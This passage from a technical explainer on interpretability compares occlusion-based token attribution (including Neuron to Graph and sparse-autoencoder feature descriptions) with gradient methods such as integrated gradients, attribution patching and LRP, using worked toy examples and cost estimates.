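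Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, where n is the number of context tokens. For 20 tokens, that is about 170 to 690 runs, so testing all 190 pairs may be simpler for a short prompt. ProxySPEX has the advantage when the prompt is longer or the groups are larger. It works less well when the interactions aren't nested. A unit that fires when exactly one of two tokens is present is difficult, because neither token has any effect on average.

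Both methods measure the model's outputs. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but they removed heads instead of tokens and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Ma and colleagues similarly used features in place of tokens. Either algorithm could measure a unit's activation without being changed, but it is still untested whether a few small groups of tokens explain a typical unit's activation.

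### Finding a sufficient context

The last remedy is to find a small set of tokens that keeps the unit active without the rest. A greedy search starts with the full prompt and tries removing each context token, one at a time. It permanently removes the token whose loss lowers the activation least, then repeats this on the shorter prompt. It stops when any further removal would take the activation below a threshold, such as half its original value.

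On the AND unit, the search stops immediately and keeps both tokens. On the OR unit, it removes one token and keeps the other, which shows that a single token is enough but not that the removed token would also have been enough. Which token it keeps depends on how the program breaks ties. Repeating the search with the kept token removed from the start would find the duplicate.

A search that starts from an empty context and adds tokens one at a time fails on the AND unit. Adding A or B alone has no effect, so there is no basis for choosing the first token.

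With 20 context tokens, the backward search takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs after the original run. No token can be dropped from the set it finds, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose a unit fires if A is present, or if B and C are both present. Removing any single token from the full prompt has no effect, so the search may remove A first. It then keeps B and C, although A alone would have been enough. Guaranteeing the smallest set can require testing every subset.

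For neurons, the closest published procedure is Neuron to Graph's truncation, which can't remove unnecessary tokens from the middle of the text. For outputs, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores and had Llama-3-8B answer the question again. Its answers improved on two datasets, so the selected sentences were often sufficient for a good answer, though not necessarily for the model's original response.

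## From scores to highlighted tokens and descriptions of a feature

The occlusion scores for one prompt explain one activation. Describing what a unit responds to in general requires combining scores from many prompts and testing the resulting description on new text. Neuron to Graph does both for neurons, and researchers later adapted it to sparse-autoencoder features.

### How Neuron to Graph builds a graph

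In *N2G*, Foote and colleagues take a neuron's top activating examples from Neuroscope, an online collection of the 20 texts that most activate each neuron. The token with the highest activation in each text becomes the target. The program cuts the context to the shortest stretch that keeps half the target's activation, then replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token. It marks a token as important if replacing it lowers the target's activation by more than 75%.

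Cutting the text before scoring its tokens can remove a token that contributes to the activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the full text and 5.2 on the last eight tokens alone. The program keeps only those eight, so it never scores an earlier token that supplied the other 4.8. But cutting first helps when a word appears twice and either copy is enough to activate the neuron. The shortened text contains only the copy nearer the target, so that copy scores highly instead of zero.

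The program also creates variations of each text by using BERT to generate substitutes for the important tokens. In the longer paper, *Neuron to Graph*, Foote and colleagues use DistilBERT, a smaller, faster version of BERT, and keep a variation only if the target retains at least half its activation.

The program then stores all these texts in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. It enters each text backwards, starting with the target. It keeps the important context tokens and replaces the others with wildcards, which match any token. The end of each path holds the neuron's activation as a fraction of its maximum in the training data.

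For "Everyone in the office came except", only "Everyone" has a relative drop above 0.75. With an asterisk for each wildcard, the path reads

Everyone \* \* \* \* except.

If the unit's maximum activation is 5.0, the path stores 4.0/5.0 = 0.8. If BERT's substitute "Nobody" gives an activation of 3.5 at "except", the program adds a second path that stores 3.5/5.0 = 0.7.

To predict activations on new text, the program starts at each token and works backwards through the trie. In "Nobody at the party danced except", it finds the second path and predicts 0.7 at "except". Each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so in "Everyone came except", where one token separates the two words instead of four, the program predicts 0 even though the real unit might well fire there.

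The drawn graph leaves out the wildcards and merges identical tokens at the same depth. It would show "Everyone" and "Nobody" leading to "except" without distances, so a reader would expect the unit to fire in "Everyone came except". The graph therefore appears to cover more inputs than the trie does, and the published test results apply only to the trie.

### How well the graphs predict

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. This took about 48 hours, or roughly nine seconds per neuron, on a single T4, a modest graphics processor. For each neuron, they used 10 of the 20 texts to build the graph and the other 10 to test it. They counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation there exceeded half its maximum.

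They measured precision, the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall, the share of real firings that the graph predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. They compared the graphs with two simple lookup tables built from the same ten texts. The token lookup predicts the highest activation recorded for a token, whatever the context. The five-token lookup makes a prediction only if the five preceding tokens also match.

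| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token lookup F1 | Five-token lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both lookups in every layer. In layer 0, the token lookup had a recall of 0.89 but a precision of only 0.45, and the five-token lookup had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.13. The graphs nearly matched the token lookup's recall with much better precision, so the context tokens they keep help predict when a neuron fires. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the occlusion scores, though, because the graphs also benefit from the BERT variations.

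F1 falls with depth because later neurons respond to more abstract concepts. According to Foote and colleagues, early neurons tend to fire on a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones respond to concepts that many different words can express. For example, one neuron in layer 3 responds to text about software licensing. Ten texts cover only part of such a neuron's behaviour, and a trie can match only exact tokens.

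Precision fell further than recall, so false alarms are the bigger problem in later layers. *N2G* suggests that the graphs over-generalise and miss details of the context. The cutoff of 0.75 may contribute. If a neuron depends on three context tokens and replacing any one of them lowers its activation by 60 percent, all three become wildcards. The graph then predicts that the neuron fires on the target token after almost any words.

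The scores would probably be lower on ordinary text, because the test texts also came from the 20 that activate each neuron most. Suppose a graph catches every firing and gives one false alarm per 1,000 tokens. Its precision is about 0.5 if the neuron fires once per 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.01 if the neuron fires once per 100,000 tokens. The model was also a favourable choice, because its SoLU activation function encourages each neuron to respond to a single thing.

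The graphs are also easy to search. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs with the same token in both the context and the firing positions, and found a neuron that fires on repeated sequences of almost any kind, such as "ab … ab". They also compared graphs and found 60 pairs of neurons with more than 90 percent overlap in both their context tokens and their firing tokens.

### OpenAI's version for sparse-autoencoder features

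Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the method to measure precision with little compute. Earlier researchers at the company had found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well in their automated test, although the word alone doesn't activate the unit, so the description has high recall but poor precision. Occlusion would have revealed the error, since replacing "don't" should lower the activation at "stop".

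For each feature, Gao and colleagues randomly sample up to 16 texts where it is active, rather than taking the texts where it is most active. They shorten each text as Neuron to Graph does, then replace each position with padding and turn that position into a wildcard if the feature still activates. The result is a set of short token sequences with wildcards. They measure recall on another 16 random activations.

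They used these descriptions to compare autoencoders of the same size with a similar number of active features. TopK's recall was more than 1.5 times ReLU's, and its precision was only slightly lower. They take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. A ReLU feature can be weakly active in many unrelated texts. No short pattern will predict those activations, and TopK sets most of them to zero.

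Two examples from Gao and colleagues show how much descriptions vary in quality. One feature responds to words for pranks and puns, including "Prankster" as the name of a character's ability in a game. Its description has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so nearly every predicted activation is real, but almost half of the real ones are missed. The other feature is active among the digits of timestamps, dates and reference numbers. Its description has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The first description probably does better because "Prankster" recurs exactly in new texts, while a particular run of digits rarely does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only very simple patterns.

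They also tested all the descriptions of an autoencoder at once. They replaced each feature's activation with the value its description predicted, rebuilt the layer from these values and measured how well GPT-2 Small then predicted text. Before doing so, they multiplied each feature's predictions s by a constant c to bring them close to the true activations a. The constant that minimises the average squared error E[(a − cs)²] is

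c = E[sa] / E[s²].

The descriptions preserved more of GPT-2's predictive ability than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. This test measures the model's output, so the descriptions could do well by being right about the features that matter most for prediction.

A high average score can also be misleading. If an autoencoder has 2,048 features and 512 of them are active at every token, a typical feature is active a quarter of the time. Gao and colleagues point out that such features are trivial to describe, because a pattern that matches almost everything is often right.

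### Features of whole reasoning steps

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Neuron to Graph to features that describe a whole step of a model's written reasoning. Their encoder is a transformer initialized from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and trained further. It reads a step together with the preceding text and produces one set of feature activations for the step. The results therefore concern internal features of a newly trained network, not of a layer in the original model.

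Yang and colleagues trained versions with a target of 3, 5 or 10 for the sum of all feature activations in a step. A lower target favors fewer or weaker activations. The table gives the graphs' F1 scores on three kinds of text.

| Target | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

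They conclude that a tight limit forces several concepts into one feature, making that feature harder to describe. The results for competition mathematics fit this less well, because the tightest version did better than the middle one. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite for token features, which were easier to describe in autoencoders with fewer active features.

These F1 scores are not comparable with those for neurons. With a target of 10, 29 percent of the features were active in an average step of the school mathematics problems. For a feature active in 29 percent of steps, always predicting "active" gives a precision of 0.29, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.45. The graphs scored higher than that, but for a neuron that fires on one token in thousands, always predicting "active" would give an F1 close to zero.

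### Drawing firing and cause in two colours

Occlusion scores can add a second colour to the usual display of a unit's activations, marking the tokens that made it fire. Neuron to Graph colours firing tokens red and context tokens blue in its graphs, and the same scheme works on ordinary text.

For red, the investigator divides the activation at each token by the unit's maximum. For blue, the investigator chooses one target token and uses the relative drop of every token before it. If the invented unit has a maximum of 5.0 and is off before "except", its display has these values:

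| Token | Red (firing) | Blue (cause) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0.80 |
| in | 0 | 0.025 |
| the | 0 | −0.05 |
| office | 0 | 0.10 |
| came | 0 | 0.25 |
| except | 0.80 | (target) |

A unit can fire on a token that also causes it to fire later, so the two colours need separate places, such as the background for red and an underline for blue. The blue values apply to a single target token. If the unit fires on several tokens, the display should mark the chosen target and redraw the blue when the reader selects another. Summing the blue values over all targets would make early tokens look important only because more targets follow them.

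Negative scores need a third colour. Treating them as zero would hide tokens that suppress the unit.

The colour scale also matters because many programs give the highest value in each text the brightest colour. If the largest relative drop in a prompt is 0.04, the token responsible would look as important as "Everyone" does here. A fixed scale from 0 to 1 avoids this. Printing the activation at the target shows whether the unit was firing strongly.

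### Thresholds, averages and the choice of examples

Many displays show only tokens that score above a cutoff. At 0.75, the example shows only "Everyone", and a reader might conclude that "came" is irrelevant, even though replacing it removes a quarter of the activation. At 0.2, both words appear. In a trie, a lower cutoff leaves fewer wildcards, so more tokens must match exactly, which tends to raise precision and lower recall.

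Averaging scores over many texts can hide causes too. Suppose a unit has 20 top activating examples. "Everyone" appears in ten of them and "Nobody" in the other ten, each with a relative drop of 0.8. Each word averages only 0.4 over all 20 texts, which looks like a moderate effect, but 0.8 over the ten texts that contain it. With the second kind of average, though, a word that appears once with a score of 0.9 would rank first. Showing how many texts contain each word beside its average lets a reader discount such words.

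Averaging scores by distance from the target can also hide important tokens. For the neuron that depends on "idae", the distance between "idae" and the target differs in each text, so the average at any one distance may be small. Neuron to Graph avoids these problems by storing a separate path for each text instead of an average, so a neuron with two unrelated triggers gets two branches.

The choice of texts also shapes the description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B describe features from 40 short texts each, with the active tokens marked. When they used only the top activating examples, the descriptions were often concise and accurate for those texts but missed weaker activations. When they drew equally from each tenth of the activation range, some descriptions became too broad to be useful.

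Two of their tests can reveal when a description leaves out the context. In the detection test, a language model reads the description and decides which whole texts activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the right ones. A description that names only the firing tokens, such as "the word 'except'", can still do well at fuzzing but tends to do worse at detection, especially when the tokens are common. An obvious remedy is to give the describing model the blue tokens as well as the red ones.

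### Trying the tokens in other texts

A highlight shows that a token mattered in one text. Inserting the token into an unrelated text tests whether it can activate the unit there. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies this test to features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's top tokens into the web text, alone, as short phrases, or with the words that usually precede them.

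Across 22 combinations, 45 to 90 percent of the features became more active with at least one way of inserting tokens. This range includes small effects, some of which could be due to chance because each feature was tested in several ways. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 out of 100 features showed large effects. A few words were therefore enough to activate many features that a reader might have labelled "reasoning" from their top examples.

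The researchers chose the tokens by the feature's average activation on them, so these are red tokens, not blue ones. If a feature fires at "bank" only after "river", inserting "bank" alone would not activate it. Also inserting the words that usually precede "bank" helps if "river" is one of them. Occlusion scores could improve the test by identifying which context words to insert with the firing token, including distant ones.

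For 248 features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary texts meant to activate them and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave them inactive. None of the features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The criteria were strict, and a model may still represent reasoning across many features. But the result is a reason to be cautious about labels that a language model assigns from example texts. In the work on step-level features, Gemini 3 Pro put 40 percent of the patterns from one autoencoder in the category "reasoning".

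A description can also be too broad, covering texts that don't activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They used no written description, so a bad description could not cause a low score.

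Most features in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had good sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, only 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. The top examples of these less sensitive features did not reveal the problem. People compared new texts with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from texts that activate it, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

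Occlusion scores alone can't reveal this problem, because they are computed on texts where the feature is already active. "Watermelon" may have a relative drop of 1 in every top example, even though the feature stays off in many other sentences about watermelons. An investigator can look for the missing condition by taking a sentence where the feature stays off and changing its words, one at a time, to match a sentence where the feature is active.

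Tian and colleagues also found that many features did not activate on their own examples when the text was shortened to ten tokens on each side of the active token. A display with a fixed window this narrow can therefore omit the tokens that caused the activation. It is safer to shorten a text only while the activation stays above half its original value, as Neuron to Graph does.

### Causes and effects in one description

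Even a complete account of what activates a feature doesn't explain how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates mainly in text about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model produced words about war. Together, the activating text and the output suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Occlusion could highlight the business words that activate the feature but would not reveal the connection with war.

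Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on a feature's top activating examples with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. For the input test, a language model used the description to write sentences that should or should not activate the feature. For the output test, another model matched the description to text generated while the feature was amplified. Descriptions based on activating examples usually did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens usually did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two generally gave the best results on both tests.

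They also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. They covered different but compatible aspects for 23 percent, and the output description was a more general version of the input one for another 23 percent. The remaining 13 percent had no clear relation. The input descriptions came from texts that marked the tokens where the feature fired, without occlusion scores. Better highlights might improve these descriptions, but only in how they describe the feature's inputs.

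Output descriptions can also help when no known text activates a feature, which leaves no tokens to highlight. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used words from these descriptions to activate 491 residual-stream features that a public database listed as dead, meaning that no text in its dataset had activated them. Once a feature has an activating prompt, an investigator can compute occlusion scores for it.

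Whether a feature's inputs or outputs are easier to describe may depend on the layer. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* matches features to input tokens by their weights, and also to the output tokens they promote. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features matched a coherent group of input tokens, but hardly any did after the first third of the layers. The share that promoted a coherent group of output tokens rose from near zero to over half in the last layer. Occlusion can reveal a late feature that depends on a combination of earlier words, which weights alone can't do, but it may return a long list of words with no obvious theme.

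Paulo and colleagues found such a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. It makes the model produce words about reputation, and it activates where such words are likely to come next. They could not find a simple description of the texts that activate it. The highlighted words would differ from one text to the next, because many different sentences can lead up to the word "reputation".

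## How gradient-based attribution differs on the same unit

Gradient-based attribution scores each token by how the unit's activation would respond to very small changes in that token's embedding, without removing any tokens. For a single unit, this takes far less computation than occlusion, but the two methods can give the same token quite different scores.

### The gradient of one unit

The derivative of the activation with respect to one number in a token's embedding is the rate at which the activation changes as that number increases and everything else stays fixed. In GPT-2 Small, each token has 768 of these derivatives, and together they form the gradient of the activation with respect to the token's embedding. With eₖ for the embedding of token k, the gradient is

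gₖ = ∂a(t, x) / ∂eₖ.

One backward pass from the unit through the earlier layers gives the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the embedding of every token in the prompt.

A highlight needs one number per token, and the gradient is a vector. Its length measures how sensitive the unit is to the token but has no sign. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the products:

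eₖ · gₖ.

A positive score means that shrinking the embedding slightly would lower the activation.

### An estimate of the occlusion score

Suppose the investigator replaces the embedding eₖ with another vector r. If the activation changed at a constant rate between the two, the new activation would be a(t, x) + (r − eₖ) · gₖ. Subtracting this from the original activation gives an estimate of the occlusion score:

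s(k, t) ≈ (eₖ − r) · gₖ.

This is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only if the slope stays about the same from the original prompt to r. When r is the zero vector, the formula becomes gradient times input, which *DEPARA* (2020) also describes as an approximation to setting the input to zero. Gradient times input estimates the occlusion score for a zero embedding, which may differ a lot from the score for a padding token or a substitute word.

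To estimate the score for another replacement, the investigator replaces r with that token's embedding. The gradient stays the same, so one backward pass yields a rough estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Measuring the same effects by occlusion would take millions of forward passes.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies the same approximation to activation patching, which runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a single internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Activation patching needs a separate run for each copied value. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the difference between each pair of values by the gradient from the second run. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses a similar formula, with zero in place of the second prompt's value, to help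 decide which features an autoencoder should keep active.

Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces of the computation, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for a whole residual stream vector. These tests measured effects on the model's output rather than on a neuron or feature, but they are still a reason for caution in token attribution. A token's embedding is the whole residual stream at its position before the first layer, so replacing a token is the kind of large change the estimate handles badly.

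The direction of an effect seems easier to predict than its size. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features and measured the model's output. When removing a feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), reduces the dependence on a single slope. The investigator chooses a baseline input, such as a prompt whose embeddings are all zero, and moves every embedding from the baseline to its real value in a straight line. At the fraction α of the way, token k has the embedding rₖ + α(eₖ − rₖ). The score is

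(eₖ − rₖ) · ∫₀¹ gₖ(α) dα,

where gₖ(α) is the gradient at that point of the path and the integral is its average over the path. In practice, software averages the gradient at a limited number of points, often ten or more.

The scores of all the tokens add up to the activation on the real prompt minus the activation on the baseline, a property called completeness. If the unit is off at the baseline, the scores divide the whole activation among the tokens.

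The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to this claim. They show that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain other sets of axioms. Investigators still have to decide whether those axioms fit their question.

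### One unit, three sets of scores

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2A + B − 1.5), where A and B are the embeddings of two tokens, reduced to single numbers. Both are 1, so the activation is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5. With zero as the replacement and the baseline, the three methods give these scores:

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
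| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Removing A leaves 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the activation drops by 1.5. The gradient with respect to A is 2, which predicts a drop of 2, to an activation of −0.5. This overestimates the drop by 0.5 because a ReLU can't output a negative number. Removing B leaves 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The unit stays on, so the slope doesn't change and the gradient's estimate of a 1.0 drop is exact.

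Attribution patching takes its gradient from the altered prompt instead. If A is missing from that prompt, the unit is off and its gradient is zero, so A would score 0. The true effect of 1.5 lies between the estimates from the original and altered prompts.

Integrated gradients scales both tokens by the same fraction α, so the ReLU receives 3α − 1.5, which is negative until α reaches 0.5. The two tokens' gradients are 0 for the first half of the path and 2 and 1 for the second half, so they average 1.0 and 0.5.

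Only these last scores sum to the activation. The gradient-times-input scores sum to 3.0 because they leave out the bias of −1.5, which belongs to neither token. The occlusion scores sum to 2.5 because, as in the earlier example, each is measured with the other token present.

Integrated gradients gives B a score of 0.5, half of its occlusion score of 1.0. Both scores are valid for different purposes. The investigator can use the occlusion score to predict what happens without B, while 0.5 is a reasonable share for B when dividing the activation of 1.5 between the two tokens. B's Shapley value is also 0.5, but integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. With a bias of −2 instead of −1.5, integrated gradients gives the tokens 0.67 and 0.33, while their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

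The scores differ from occlusion scores because all the tokens move along the path at once. If only B moves and A stays at 1, completeness makes B's score equal to its occlusion score. But this takes several backward passes to compute a value that a single run on the altered prompt would give.

### Where each method fails

Three more toy units show the main failures. In the last one, A contributes 0.9 to a JumpReLU feature's input and B contributes 0.2.

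| Unit | Activation | Token scored | Occlusion | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, A + B), with A = B = 1 | 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(A − 1.5B), with A = B = 1 | 0 | B | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1, input 1.1 | 1.1 | B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 |

The first unit is saturated, like the OR unit that either token can activate. A + B is 2, above the ceiling of 1, so neither changing A slightly nor removing it lowers the activation. Integrated gradients includes gradients from points where A + B is below 1, so it gives each token 0.5.

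A ReLU's output has no upper limit of its own, but earlier layers can impose one. For example, an attention weight can't exceed 1. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.99, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's attention score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The gradient through that weight is then small for whatever made the score high, even if removing it would shift attention to other tokens.

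The second unit is inactive because B suppresses it. Its input is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and small changes to either token leave it below zero, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients also gives both tokens a score of zero, because α − 1.5α is negative along the whole path. Occlusion reveals the suppression, since removing B raises the activation from 0 to 1. Taking the gradient of the pre-activation also helps explain why the feature did not fire, as it gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −1.5.

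In the earlier JumpReLU example, removing B takes the input just below the threshold and switches the feature off. The gradient predicts a drop in activation of only 0.2, because above the threshold the activation changes one for one with the input, and this slope is the same however close the input is to the threshold.

Integrated gradients does even worse. The feature is on only for the last 9 percent of the path, so B scores 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 and A scores 0.082. These scores sum to 0.1, which is 1.0 less than the activation. The difference is the height of the jump, which derivatives do not capture. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states the sum property for functions that are differentiable everywhere. The property still holds when a function has a kink, as ReLU does, but fails when it has a jump. For JumpReLU and TopK features, the investigator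 should therefore apply integrated gradients to the pre-activation.

### How often thresholds matter in real autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how badly gradients predict features that switch on and off. Li removed features rather than tokens, setting one active feature to zero and comparing the resulting changes in the next layer's features with the changes that gradients predicted. The main tests used Pythia-70M, a small research model, with TopK autoencoders that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position.

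Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases across five published pairs of autoencoders. The usual gradient-based prediction assumes that the set of active features stays the same. On the main pair, its median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li then added the predicted changes to every feature's pre-activation and applied TopK again, which cut the error to 0.121. The derivatives had predicted the pre-activations fairly well, and most of the error came from ignoring the TopK cutoff.

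On a comparable pair of ReLU autoencoders, the errors were only 0.075 and 0.022. Features also crossed zero there, in 69 percent of cases, but a ReLU feature's activation changes gradually as it crosses zero, whereas a TopK feature's activation jumps when the feature enters or leaves the active set. In those TopK cases, the activation changed by a median of 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as the pre-activation.

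Li defines the margin of a JumpReLU feature as its pre-activation minus its threshold, but measures only TopK and ReLU pairs. A JumpReLU feature's activation also jumps at its threshold, so similar errors are likely when the pre-activation is close to the threshold. How often that happens is an open question.

The size of the change also matters. When Li weakened a feature by 10 percent instead of removing it, the active set changed in only 19 to 25 percent of cases, and the usual prediction had an error of 0.017 on the main pair. Replacing a token is a much larger change because it usually affects many features at once. When Li removed all 16 active features at a position, applying TopK again no longer helped. It gave an error of 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the usual prediction. Averaging the derivatives over five points along the path and then applying TopK again kept the error at or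 below 0.124.

The predictions that were more accurate about the model's internal features were less accurate about its output. Li measured accuracy on the output by putting the predicted features back into the model and comparing the resulting change in its choice between singular and plural verbs with the true change.

### What each method costs

Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model. For a prompt with 100 tokens to score, the totals in forward passes are roughly as follows.

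| Method | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 101 | 101 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2,001 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 30 | 20,010 |

The occlusion runs produce the activations of every unit at every position, so studying more units takes no extra compute, only storage. A gradient requires a new backward pass for each unit and each target position, but each pass covers all the tokens. With these numbers, gradient times input takes less compute for fewer than 50 combinations of unit and position, and occlusion takes less for more than 50.

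Whether gradient-based attribution or occlusion is faster depends on the number of causes and effects being scored. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which involves 120,000 possible causes and one effect, the output. Scoring 100 tokens for thousands of features involves few causes and many effects, which favours occlusion.

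Prefix caching and stopping at the unit's layer both reduce the computation in each run. Replacing token 80 can't change the vectors at the 79 positions before it, so the software can store those from the original run and recompute only the rest. Over 100 tokens, this roughly halves occlusion's computation. For a unit in the fourth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, a run that stops at that layer needs only about a third of the usual computation. Stopping there helps occlusion and gradient-based attribution equally, because the backward pass also starts at the unit. The backward pass needs more memory, though, because the software has to keep the intermediate values of every layer it passes through.

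Derivatives can also be calculated forwards, from one token to all the units at once. This takes one pass per token, as occlusion does, but yields only an estimate. Li timed such an approach for 48 changes at one position. On an Nvidia A100 processor, the estimates took 10.3 milliseconds and exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds.

### Access, and inputs that no token has

Occlusion works through a website that displays feature activations without giving access to the model's weights. Gradient-based attribution requires the weights or a service that computes derivatives on request. It also requires a usable derivative at every step between the embeddings and the unit.

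Gradients also describe inputs that the model never receives. GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings are separate points in a 768-dimensional space. The gradient describes how the unit's activation changes a tiny distance from one of these points, where there is usually no other token. Integrated gradients evaluates the model at points such as half the embedding of "Everyone", with every other token's embedding halved as well. Occlusion with a real word uses only embeddings that the model was trained on, though the resulting sentence may be unusual.

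Normalisation can make this a practical problem. Llama has no position vectors in its embeddings, and before the first attention block it divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. If the investigator halves an embedding, the divisor halves too, and the block receives almost the same vector as before. (A small constant in the formula, which prevents division by zero, makes a slight difference.)

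An earlier token can influence a neuron in the first MLP block only through the first attention block. The model normalises the input to that attention block, so shrinking the token's embedding has almost no effect on the neuron. The token's gradient times input is therefore close to zero, even if swapping the token for another word would switch the neuron off. In GPT-2, normalisation only partly cancels the shrinking, because the model adds a position vector to the embedding first.

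### Gradients with frozen parts

Several newer methods change the backward pass to avoid such problems. Many derive from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the value to be explained and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, in proportion to what they contributed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in every layer add up to the same total, normally an output logit. In the example unit ReLU(2A + B − 1.5), tokens A and B contribute 2 and 1, so LRP would divide the activation of 1.5 into 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B if the bias gets no share.

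AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends LRP to attention. An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and AttnLRP splits the product's score equally between them. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version that multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs only one backward pass.

*Latent Feature Attribution*, a documentation page for the AttnLRP library LXT, shows how to compute these scores at any layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In its example, the scores explain why the model completes "My cats love to play with my" with "dogs", so they are shares of an output logit. To explain a unit instead, one would start the backward pass at that unit.

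Splitting a product's score equally between its two factors makes the factors' scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computing 2 × 3 first gives 12 to the factor 4 and 6 each to 2 and 3, while computing 3 × 4 first gives 12 to 2 and 6 each to 3 and 4. Occlusion gives each factor 24 in either order, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Integrated gradients from zero gives each factor 8.

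You et al. also built two small image classifiers that used the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, while occlusion and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for both. The scores were for the classifiers' outputs, but AttnLRP's rule would apply to a unit in the same way.

### Neurons as targets

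*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses a related method, RelP, to trace which neurons influence one another. RelP treats three things as constants during the backward pass: the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor by which Llama's activation function multiplies its input. The forward pass stays the same, so the neurons keep their real activations. With the divisor fixed, halving an embedding also halves its contribution, and the cancellation in the first layer disappears.

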